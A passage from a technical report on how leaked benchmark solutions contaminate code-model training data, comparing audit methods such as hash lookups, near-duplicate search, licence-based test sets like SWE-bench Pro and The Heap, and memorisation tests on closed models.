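| Riddell and colleagues | StarCoder's Python data, 60 GB | Solution with passage, text or structure score of 100 | 31 (18.9%) |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile, GitHub part | Same | 20 (12.2%) |
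| Yang and colleagues | The Stack, 4 GB sample | Embeddings and language model | 31 (18.9%) |
| Yang and colleagues | StarCoder's data, 2.4 GB sample | Same | 26 (15.9%) |
| Yang and colleagues | RedPajama, 16 GB sample | Same | 14 (8.5%) |

Both teams searched StarCoder's Python data, so the corpus can't explain the difference between the first two rows. The size of the unit matters more. The average file in that collection has about 5,000 characters, so a 200-character solution makes up 4% of it, far too little to meet Zhou and colleagues' threshold. Their human check didn't change the HumanEval result, because the program flagged only three pairs and the annotators accepted all three.

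The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. If Riddell and colleagues had counted every item with a match above 90 in The Stack, the rate would have been 39.6%, and with a threshold of 80 it would have been 63.4%. Many of the added matches would be ordinary code with a similar structure.

Two teams each found exactly 31 items in The Stack, but the equal counts are a coincidence. Yang and colleagues used a broader definition of a match but searched a sample about a fifteenth the size of Riddell and colleagues' data, so the two sets may contain quite different items. Searching the full corpus with Yang and colleagues' method would probably find more, though more text doesn't always yield more matches, since their largest sample, from RedPajama, had the fewest.

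The lowest rate is the most relevant to a file-hash audit, but it is probably still too high an estimate of what hashes would match, because a whole file that matches at a similarity of 0.7 can differ in many bytes. The higher rates measure how often training data contain a function that resembles the reference solution, which doesn't establish that anyone copied the benchmark.

### A leaked solution or the obvious one

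HumanEval has an item that asks for the sum of two numbers. Its solution is `return x + y`, and Riddell and colleagues found at least ten perfect matches in The Pile. These matches say nothing about a leak, because almost any programmer would write the same line. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(match | copied) / P(match | written independently)

For `return x + y`, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. For a long function with unusual names and an unusual order of steps, the lower of the two probabilities is tiny, so a single match is strong evidence of copying or of a common source.

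Mistakes in benchmark solutions are especially useful for identifying copies. MBPP's solution for counting the positive numbers in a list tests `num >= 0`, so it also counts zeros. A function in a corpus with the same mistake and the same names would be hard to explain as a coincidence. The perfect matches that Riddell and colleagues list for this item test `v <= 0` and `num == 9`, so they are not copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found errors in the solutions or tests of six other MBPP tasks, which an auditor could use in the same way.

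The text around a matching solution can also help show whether it was copied. HumanEval's prompts contain worked examples, and the prompt for summing the numbers from 1 to n has five, including the result 465 for n = 30. A loop that adds up numbers is a standard exercise, but one that appears next to the same five examples probably comes from the benchmark. Several matching items in one file also point to copying, even if each is simple.

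File hashes are useful here only after another method, such as full-text search, has found a file with the matching function. The auditor can then hash the whole file and look it up in Software Heritage to see when the archive's crawler first found it. If that was before the benchmark's release, which was in 2021 for both HumanEval and MBPP, the file's author can't have copied the published benchmark. The benchmark's solution may still derive from that code, or both may come from the same tutorial.

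Researchers disagree on whether independently written solutions should count as contamination. Di and colleagues exclude trivial tasks because they occur throughout tutorials and textbooks, which removes 18.61% of the pairs that TRACER would otherwise report. Spiesberger and colleagues count as contamination any training sample that teaches the model to solve the item, whoever wrote it. Excluding trivial tasks is better for detecting whether benchmark material entered a corpus, but the broader definition is better for judging a score, because a model can benefit from an equivalent exercise even if its author didn't know about MBPP.

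## SWE-bench Pro and The Heap, two test sets chosen for their licences

Researchers can build a test set from code that model developers are unlikely to train on, instead of searching a corpus for leaked items. For this reason, two test sets from 2025 use code under copyleft licences, which are restrictive licences such as the GPL. SWE-bench Pro tests coding agents on fixing bugs and adding features in real projects, and The Heap is a large collection of source files for experiments with code models.

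### The licence argument

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-Bench Pro* that projects under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 are the most likely to end up in training data. They also argue that the GPL creates a legal barrier for companies, so GPL code is unlikely to be in the training sets of proprietary models. They do not describe comparing their items with any corpus.

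Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Heap* that copyleft code is unattractive as training data for a commercial product, because people who build on the model's output may have to publish their own programs. They acknowledge that choosing files by licence doesn't fully prevent overlap with other datasets, so they also checked for it.

The deterrent is stronger for some copyleft licences than for others. Weak ones, such as the Mozilla Public License, cover only the licensed code and changes to it. The GPL extends to larger programs that include the code, and the AGPL also applies when someone runs the program as an online service. The Heap contains code under all of these licences.

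### How Katzy and colleagues built and checked The Heap

The researchers searched GitHub for copyleft repositories in 57 programming languages. They took the most-starred repositories created between January 2008 and August 2024, up to 50,000 per language. After excluding files with fewer than 10 words or more than 10 megabytes, they had 97.0 million files. They then removed the 60% that duplicated other files in the collection, which left 38.7 million.

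They then compared these files with five public datasets:

- The Stack v2
- the first version of The Stack
- RedPajama's GitHub data
- GitHub Code
- CodeParrot, which contains Python files

Before comparing two files, a program removed all comments, spaces and line breaks from both. It then computed a SHA-256 hash of what remained. The following two files have different git hashes, but the program reduces both to `defadd(a,b):returna+b`:

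```
# Licensed under GPL-3.0
def add(a, b): return a + b
```

```
def add(a,b):
    return a+b
```

This matters for copyleft code because someone who copies a file may delete its licence notice. But the auditor then needs the text of every file in the corpus, not just a list of git hashes like the one BigCode publishes for The Stack v2.

To find near-duplicates, Katzy and colleagues used MinHash-LSH with a similarity threshold of 0.7, as BigCode did, but with shingles of seven characters instead of five tokens. A short edit changes a smaller share of these shingles. A file of 1,000 characters has 994 of them, and replacing one character changes seven. With k changes far apart, the similarity is (994 − 7k)/(994 + 7k), which stays above 0.7 for up to 25 changes. If the same file has 200 tokens, the limit with BigCode's shingles is only six changes. Katzy and colleagues also tuned the search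 to miss fewer duplicates, which produces more false matches. This is the right choice for a test set, because a false match removes only one usable file.

The Heap keeps files that match those in other datasets. Each file has two columns per dataset, one for exact duplicates and one for near-duplicates, so users can filter out files that overlap with the training data of the model they want to test. The paper doesn't give the number of files marked as duplicates.

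The paper on The Heap shows a sample entry, `kernel.lisp`, from a repository under version 2 of the GPL. The columns mark the file as an exact duplicate of one in The Stack v2, but not of any in the first version. If the entry is real and not an illustration, a copyleft file got past BigCode's licence filter. BigCode may have overlooked the licence or found the file in another repository. The project could also have changed its licence in the year between the archive copy behind The Stack v2 and September 2024, when Katzy and colleagues collected the file.

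### How long the check remains valid

If a Heap file has no match in a finished model's training corpus, copies that appear later don't change that result. But each new corpus needs a new check, and The Stack v3 is newer than all five datasets on the paper's list. Its crawl of GitHub continued until August 2025, a year after the cut-off for repositories in The Heap. Katzy and colleagues planned to run new datasets through the same process.

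The Heap contains the unaltered text of its files, so an auditor could find identical copies in The Stack v3 by hashing each file the same way and looking up the result. To find copies that differ in comments or spacing, the auditor would also have to process the text of The Stack v3.

The check has gaps for older models too. Katzy and colleagues left out The Pile because its files no longer have language labels, which the program needs to recognise comments. An experimenter who tests Pythia, which trained on The Pile, therefore can't rely on The Heap's columns. Katzy and colleagues also left out another dataset, CodeClippy, because its labels were wrong. They mention that whole-file comparison also misses single functions copied into other files.

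Publishing a test set creates a further risk, because other developers can train on it. Katzy and colleagues allow only research use of The Heap and hope that the licences will deter developers from training on it. They also expect that statistical tests will eventually be able to detect whether a model has trained on the dataset as a whole.

### How Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, divided SWE-bench Pro's 1,865 items into three sets:

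| Set | Items | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft repositories | Anyone can download the items |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other copyleft repositories | Private, for later checks of overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories bought from startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

Only the public and held-out sets of SWE-bench Pro rely on licences to keep their code out of training data. The commercial set relies on secrecy, which better protects it from ending up in public corpora.

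To make an item, Deng and colleagues compared two consecutive commits, one before and one after a change. The differences in test files became the test patch, and all other differences became the gold patch. People then rewrote the available descriptions of the change and added requirements that the tests check, so searching a corpus for the benchmark's task statement won't find the original issue.

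The gold patches are much larger than in earlier versions of SWE-bench, averaging 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. One item asks the model to let Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, import data from Google Books. Meeting its requirements means changing at least four source files. An auditor would have to hash each of these, and a match for one would show that only part of the answer had leaked.

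After later edits, such items are also much more likely to match in part than in full. In the earlier example, a file edited every six months on average had about a 5% chance of being unchanged after 18 months. If an item has four such files, edited independently, the chance that at least one is unchanged is about 18%, but the chance that all four are is less than one in 100,000. Exact hashes would therefore mostly find fragments of the answer, unless the auditor also hashes the later versions.

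### The AgentSeal audit

In 2026, AgentSeal's developers used their free leak-finding tool to check all 731 public items in SWE-bench Pro. *AgentSeal*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes the results and links to a fuller report with evidence for each item. The tool is still in beta, and no independent replication seems to have been published.

| Finding | Number | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
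| Text overlap with the tool's own index | 12 items (1.6%) | The index contains some of the same text |
| Probable match with a repository in The Stack v2 | 76 "source repositories" | The project was probably in the dataset |
| Gold patch text in other repositories | 234 items (32%) | Public copies exist, with unknown dates |
| Gold patch in a default branch | About 75% of items | The fix is public in a main line of development |
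| Test code visible in the original pull request | 148 items (20.2%) | A model could have seen the tests |

The developers consider the 12 text overlaps and the 76 probable repository matches the best evidence. The overlaps are direct, but the post doesn't specify which texts the index contains. The repository matches come from a Bloom filter, which can produce false positives. The figure of 76 can't be literally correct, because the public set has only 11 source repositories.

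It probably refers to 76 items. Deng and colleagues took 50 to 100 items from each repository, so two repositories would account for at least 100. If a matching repository counts for all its items, the 76 come from only one of the 11 repositories. As with the repository lookups by Ramos and colleagues, such a match wouldn't show that the dataset contained the repaired files.

The count of 148 items with visible tests is surprisingly low. Scale AI took the test patches from public commits, so almost all the tests in the public set should be visible in the projects' histories. AgentSeal looked at pull requests and may have missed many of them.

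### Why 32% is not a leak rate

The 234 items are those whose gold patch AgentSeal found outside the original repository. Patches this long are unlikely to match by coincidence, so most of the matches are probably copies. But a public copy isn't necessarily in a training corpus, and the tool had no dates for this run. Somebody may have made the copy after a model's training cutoff, or copied it from SWE-bench Pro to run the benchmark.

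The copies are also not independent. A fork contains every fix the project had made when it was forked, so one fork can account for dozens of items. *AgentSeal* doesn't separate forks from teaching material, evaluation code and other copies, and describes the 234 items as a list for further investigation. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) similarly counted a match in its own searches only after one of the researchers had reviewed the original source.

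The true leak rate could also be higher than 32%. A corpus that includes the original repository can contain the fix even if nobody has copied it, and AgentSeal may have missed edited copies.

### Sorting the copies by date

Software Heritage's records could narrow this down, but the first-occurrence query isn't enough. If a copy is identical to the project's own file, the query normally returns the project's original commit. A fork even shares the original commits, with their dates. To date the copy, an auditor has to find the archive's earliest visit to the copying repository at which the crawler found the file. Comparing this with a model's training cutoff sorts the copies as follows:

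| Archive's record of the copy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Crawler found it before the cutoff | Available for training |
| Crawler found it after the cutoff, commit dated earlier | Undecided |
| Crawler found it after the cutoff, commit also dated later | Probably too late for training |
| No record | Undecided |

In the third case, a fork or another copy may have been available earlier, so the auditor has to check every repository that contains the file.

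The archive's downloadable provenance index ends nine months before SWE-bench Pro came out, so it offers a quick first test. If the index links a fix to the copying repository, the copy can't have come from the benchmark. Without such a link, the test is inconclusive.

The auditor should record the licence of each copying repository as well as the dates. The original fix has been public since the project released it, so a copy makes a difference mainly when a corpus excludes the original because of its licence. A fork that still has its GPL notice will probably be excluded too, but an early copy that has lost the notice may not be.

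### How much protection a licence provides

Jahanshahi and Mockus traced only about one in 200 files in The Stack v2 to restrictively licensed projects. But benchmark developers need to know what share of copyleft files ended up in The Stack v2. That share could be much larger for popular projects, which people copy more often. The Heap could provide an estimate, since its columns show which of its copyleft files have duplicates in The Stack v2.

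The argument also holds only if developers filter by licence. Katzy and colleagues list no licence condition for GitHub Code and CodeParrot, so copyleft code can enter these datasets directly.

Tests on finished models provide some support for the licence argument. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about SWE-bench Verified items. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes. The same method found fewer and milder cases for SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

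Licences are only one possible reason. SWE-bench Pro is newer, so people have had less time to copy and discuss its items. Its patches are also longer, which makes them much harder to recite. Deng and colleagues count 161 items in SWE-bench Verified that need changes to one or two lines, whereas every item in SWE-bench Pro needs changes to at least about ten. A model could remember the important part of a long patch without reproducing all of it.

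The scores don't settle the question either. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 at its high setting solved 15.7% of the commercial items and 41.8% of the public ones. In a separate run with a cost limit of $2, it solved 25.9% of the public items. The public items may have leaked, but the commercial code may also be harder, which is how Deng and colleagues explain the gap. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly notes that comparing older and newer benchmarks can't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the tasks are different. The held-out set would allow a better comparison because Scale AI built it to resemble the public set, although the held-out repositories are also public.

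### How the two benchmarks are regarded now

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Besides the leaks, it found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 items that one of its models had often failed. The research group Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but labels it "Flawed". The Center for AI Safety switched its dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

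OpenAI had recommended the same switch, but withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 because of faulty items, not new evidence of leaks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public items are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286. Closer review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate review by software engineers confirmed 249. Some tests demanded details that the task didn't mention, and others accepted incomplete solutions.

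Developers still used both benchmarks in 2026. A table by R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's documentation, lists scores for Claude Fable 5 of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic noted that its screening had found signs of memorisation in some items of both benchmarks, but that the model kept its lead over its predecessor when those items were excluded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) put an asterisk next to the SWE-bench Pro score. According to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), OpenAI explained in the accompanying note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

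Scores on SWE-bench Pro depend heavily on how the test is run. In September 2026, the software vendor Morph listed a best result of 61.5% on the public set under Scale AI's standard conditions, but 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of results from model vendors. If 30% of the items are broken, a model that solved all the others would score 70%, so about 20 points of the higher score must come from broken items. Lenient tests can explain part of this, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's items. To pass many of the remaining broken items, a model would have to guess or remember an unstated detail.

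A score for the sound items alone would help, but outside researchers can't calculate one from the audit because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual items.

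## Models whose training data are undisclosed

The developers of most leading models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, don't publish the files they train on, so an auditor has no corpus to match hashes against. The auditor has to rely on what the developer chooses or is required to disclose, and on what testers can infer from the model's behaviour.

### Software Heritage's conditions for code models

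In October 2023, Software Heritage (2023) set three conditions for training models on its archive:

1. Developers release the resulting model under a suitable open licence, with its documentation and the tools needed to use it.
2. They identify the initial training data from the archive fully and precisely, for example by publishing the files' SWHIDs.
3. Where possible, authors can have their code excluded before training begins.

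One stated purpose of the second condition is to let people check whether specific code was in the training data, which is what a benchmark auditor wants to know. But the condition covers only data from the archive, so developers can still keep their other sources and their fine-tuning data secret.

StarCoder2 is the main example of a model built under these conditions. BigCode published the hashes of the source files, released the model openly and removed the code of owners who opted out. The project's co-lead von Werra praises this approach in *Hugging Face*, a statement on Software Heritage's website. The list of hashes doesn't cover the GitHub issues, pull requests and converted notebooks that BigCode also used. In slides from October 2025, Software Heritage's director Di Cosmo (2025) concluded that building a model this way is possible, "but it's hard to do it well".

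Few others seem to have followed. At a meeting in May 2026, Di Cosmo (2026) told the audience that they were all using The Stack v2 and asked which of them respected the principles. Software Heritage can set terms for using its archive, but companies can collect much of the same code directly from GitHub.

CodeCommons, which Software Heritage launched in January 2025, is meant to make compliance easier. *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (Gent, 2025) describes its goal as a very large collection of ethically sourced training code. According to the conference talk *CodeCommons*, the project will add issues, pull request discussions, licences and provenance to the archived files. Audits of SWE-bench lack issue texts, and this addition could fill that gap.

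Software Heritage also plans to compare a model's output with billions of training files to find similar code and credit its original authors. It is exploring both classical algorithms and AI for this. The same tools could find edited copies of benchmark solutions, which a hash lookup misses.

### What a published hash list reveals

Di Cosmo argues that SWHIDs make transparency easy because nobody has to share petabytes of data. At 20 bytes per hash, a list of the 3.28 billion files in The Stack v2 takes about 66 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the files.

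Anyone who has a file can compute its hash and check whether it is on the list. Nobody can reconstruct an unknown file from its hash, so private code stays secret unless someone can guess it exactly. Guessing is sometimes feasible, for example when a configuration file differs from a known template only in a four-digit code, which leaves 10,000 versions to try.

Public files have less protection, because the archive returns the content of any file it holds when given the file's SWHID. Competitors could use a published list of SWHIDs to rebuild most of a company's code corpus, including the results of its filtering. This may be one reason companies don't publish such lists.

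A hash lookup misses near-copies. An auditor could download all the listed files from the archive and compare their text with the benchmark's, but this is much more work than checking hashes, and it leaves out files that the archive doesn't have.

### Whether outsiders can check that a list is complete

A developer could leave files off the list, by mistake or on purpose, and nobody could tell from the list alone. Publishing a hash of the list before training would prevent undetected changes later, but not omissions at the start. An inspector with access to the developer's storage could compare the list with the stored data, but would still have to establish that the developer trained on those data and no others. Repeating the training on the listed files and obtaining the same model would be much better evidence, but it would cost about as much as the original training and require every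 step to be exactly reproducible.

Outsiders can look for omissions from the list by testing the model on code that isn't on it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable test in *BenchChecker*, although they developed it for models without any list. They search a repository for words that recur in similar surroundings, are rare in other repositories and are hard to guess from the preceding code. They then give the model the code before each word and count how often it produces that word.

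If the model would guess a word from an unseen repository with probability P₀, the chance of at least k correct words in n attempts is

p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

For Python, Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best. At that rate, a model should correctly guess about 4 of 50 words from a repository it was not trained on. The chance of guessing 10 or more correctly is 0.6%, so a score that high would suggest that the repository was in the training data. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project.

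These spot checks might expose the omission of a large, distinctive project, but a positive result for an unlisted repository wouldn't prove that the list is incomplete. The model could have learned the same code from a listed file. In the researchers' evaluation, 90.3% of the false alarms came from repositories that reused older code. Models don't memorise everything they train on, so a negative result proves even less and can't show that the list is complete.

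### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for the summary. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026.

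According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have to describe the kinds of data they used, name the large public datasets, and give their crawlers' names and the period of collection. For scraped content, they list the top 10% of internet domains by volume, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content*. If github.com is on that list, an auditor learns almost nothing about a particular benchmark, because the site hosts hundreds of millions of repositories besides the benchmark's. The names of public datasets are more useful. If a provider names The Stack v2, the auditor can search BigCode's list, although the provider may have filtered the dataset before training.

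*AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) calls this transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail. The first summaries support that description. Maynard compared several and found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes to every category of source, from public datasets to user data. Some providers have published nothing that researchers could find. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that many of the existing summaries were very hard to locate.

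California has a similar law, which requires a "high-level summary". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad. Neither law requires a list of files.

### Tests based on the model's predictions

Without a list of the training data, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on an item. One common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the negative log-likelihood that Ramos and colleagues used. A low perplexity means that the model predicts a text well, possibly because it was trained on that text.

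Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity identifies leaked samples, using 1,300 manually labelled benchmark samples, half of which had leaked into StarCoder's training data. They ranked the samples by perplexity and classified the lowest 100 as leaked, then the lowest 200, and so on up to 1,000. In most cases, 40% to 50% of the selected samples had actually leaked, while random selection would have given 50%.

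This test of perplexity may have been unusually hard. People had labelled only samples that the similarity search had flagged, so even the samples counted as not leaked resembled something in the training data. The leaked and non-leaked groups may also have contained different mixes of program code and code reviews, and one kind may be easier to predict than the other whether or not it leaked. Perplexity might work better on more comparable samples, but an auditor of a mixed set of benchmarks would face the same problem.

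The Poisoned Chalice, a competition in July 2026, compared more elaborate methods for determining whether a model had trained on a given source file (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*). The files the models had seen came from Stack-Edu, and the unseen ones came from The Heap, excluding any with near-duplicates in The Stack v2. Participants developed their methods on two sizes of StarCoder2, and the organisers then also tested the methods on Mellum, a model the participants hadn't been given.

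The organisers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen file above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The winner, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on the smaller StarCoder2 and 0.753 on Mellum. SERSEM gives more weight to comments, long names and other signs of individual style than to routine syntax, and also examines the model's internal activations. The other submission and the three baseline methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

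Even the winning AUC of 0.773 is too low to determine reliably whether a given file was in the training data. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen files form bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the unseen files would then find only about 10% of the seen ones. In a benchmark with 250 leaked and 250 clean items, an auditor using that threshold would find about 25 of the leaks and wrongly flag two or three clean items.

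The score may also partly reflect differences between the two sources. The Heap contains only copyleft code, whereas Stack-Edu is educational code selected from a dataset that excludes copyleft licences. Katzy and colleagues reduced this problem by training a classifier to distinguish the sources by their words and keeping only the files it misclassified. Differences in layout or structure could remain. The Mellum test wouldn't reveal them because it used data built in the same way, but running the methods on a model trained on neither source would.

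A more basic limitation of these methods is the access they require to the model. SERSEM needs the model's internal activations, and the simpler methods need the probability of each token. Companies that offer a model only as an online service usually provide neither in full.

### Finding bugs without seeing the code

Testers can still ask such a model questions. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet the text of a bug report and asked which files needed changing, without showing them any code. In a second version, they added the names of all the files in the repository. For comparison, they used bugs from five other popular Python projects in a dataset called BeetleBox, and two sets of issues from SWE-rebench, which adds new items regularly. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

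| Benchmark | All files correct, report only | At least one correct, report only | At least one correct, with file names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

The researchers emphasise the first column, where the model did about five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. Much of that gap probably comes from how many files each fix changes. When the model named one correct file on SWE-bench Verified, it usually named them all, as expected if most fixes there change a single file. On BeetleBox, it named them all in just over a quarter of such cases.

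The second column is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still large. The model may have remembered the items, it may know the layout of SWE-bench's famous projects better, or the bug reports may mention file names more often. When the researchers supplied the file names, the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the January 2025 issues disappeared, which suggests that knowledge of the projects' layout explains a good part of it. The model probably learned the layout by training on the projects, but it could have done so without seeing the fixes.

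Comparing each item with a disguised version of itself avoids differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it does. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On issues newer than the models, these changes left the success rate about the same, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks much harder. The drop shows that the models benefit from familiar code, though again not necessarily from a leaked fix.

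Reproducing unusual details of a fix is much better evidence of a leak. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, given a short piece of one task's description, could reproduce the gold patch, including the class and method names and a newly added condition. As with SWE-bench Pro, a model's failure to reproduce a whole patch proves little about whether it was trained on that patch.

### A natural experiment from 2023

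A training cutoff lets auditors compare items that could be in a model's training data with items that couldn't. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, did this for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They collected 6,738 problems from the contest site Codeforces that were older than the cutoff and 1,378 that were newer. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. They then estimated how this count related to the share of tests that the model's program passed, controlling for the problem's difficulty rating.

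For the older problems, GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions. If this is the natural logarithm, ten times as many mentions meant about 11% higher odds. For the newer problems, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to +1.4%.

The comparison across the cutoff makes this evidence persuasive. If people simply wrote more about problems that are easy for a model, the relationship should have continued after September 2021. But the statistics probably overstate the certainty, because they treat every test as an independent trial, and a wrong program usually fails many of a problem's tests together. The newer problems had also had less time to spread by July 2023, when the researchers counted the mentions, so the count may have been a poorer measure of their popularity. Roberts and colleagues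 acknowledge that unmeasured differences could also have contributed.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new tasks gives weaker evidence of leaks. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its cutoff to 32.8% on later ones. The fall could be due to leaks, or the later tasks could be harder.

### Dividing items by their public history

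Auditors can use code histories to divide a benchmark by likely exposure even if nearly all its items are older than the model's cutoff. In the second stage of BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues check whether the project's code from just before the cutoff still contains all parts of the gold patch, in the same or a similar form. If the comparison is inconclusive, they put the later code into the defective version and run the item's tests. They count an item as exposed if its fix is still present, because model developers usually train on recent copies of repositories.

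This method can detect fixes that are too small for prediction-based tests to detect. Those tests gave almost the same scores to the Astropy code before and after a fix that replaced `1` with `right`, but the project's history shows directly that the repaired line was there at the cutoff.

For StarCoder2, the whole procedure had an AUC of about 0.9 on most of six bug-fixing benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report similar results for StarCoder and CodeGen2, but these are weaker evidence because both models came out before The Stack v2, which the researchers treat as their training data. The procedure cannot be checked this way on closed models. The repository test was positive for every closed model they examined, so the division of the items depended entirely on the code history and the assumed cutoff.

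The researchers compared scores on the full SWE-bench Verified with scores on the unexposed items. Subtracting one from the other gives the results for the exposed items. For the highest-ranked agent in their comparison, which used the model Doubao-Seed, the numbers of solved items were:

| Estimated time for a human developer | Exposed items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 121 of 137 (88%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
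| 15 to 60 minutes | 132 of 170 (78%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 10 of 17 (59%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 264 of 326 (81%) | 130 of 174 (75%) |

The agent did 6.3 percentage points better on the exposed items, but those items were easier. Tasks of more than an hour make up 6% of the exposed group and 15% of the unexposed group. If both groups had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, the gap would be only about 2.5 points. Wu and colleagues stress that the ten best agents all did at least 20% worse, in relative terms, on the unexposed tasks of one to four hours than on all tasks of that length. With only 42 such tasks, a difference like the one in the table could easily be due to chance. The ten results are also not independent, because the agents attempted the same tasks and most used closely related models.

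The method probably helps create this imbalance. A long patch has more parts that somebody may later rewrite, and rewriting just one can remove the item from the exposed group. The "unexposed" items were also public at some point, so a model may have seen their fixes in an older fork or a pull request.

### What an archive could add

Software Heritage's records could measure exposure better than one copy of the official repository. For each item, an auditor would hash all the file versions that contain the fix, find the repositories that hold any of them, and count those where the archive's crawler had found the fix before the model's cutoff. Items with many early copies would form the exposed group, and items whose fixes appeared only after the cutoff would form the unexposed group. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

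The main difficulty is that widely copied items may differ from the rest in other ways. People copy useful, simple and typical code more often, and a model may handle such code better even if it never saw the particular item. A second model with a cutoff before any of the fixes became public can serve as a control. If A is the success rate of the model under test and B that of the older model, the estimated effect of exposure is

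(A_exposed − A_unexposed) − (B_exposed − B_unexposed)

Suppose the newer model solves 70% of the exposed items and 50% of the others, and the older one solves 40% and 30%. The newer model's gap is 20 points, but the older model's is 10 without any exposure, which leaves 10 points that exposure might explain. This assumes that the gap would otherwise be the same for both models. A stronger model may gain more on typical code than on unusual code, so the auditor should also compare items of similar difficulty and, if possible, from the same project.

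Copy counts for individual files would also vary more than the popularity of whole projects, which researchers sometimes use instead. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how coding agents select code to read, checked for memorisation by testing whether its results varied with a repository's number of GitHub stars. It found almost no relationship, but every repository in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so models may have seen them all.

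Gaps in the archive are another source of error. If the crawler missed the early copies of a fix, the item ends up in the wrong group or drops out of the comparison. Exposed items in the unexposed group make the two groups more alike, so the test will tend to underestimate the effect of a leak. The test could instead overestimate it if the crawler visits popular projects more often, because the misclassified items would then come mainly from obscure projects, whose code may be harder for a model for other reasons.
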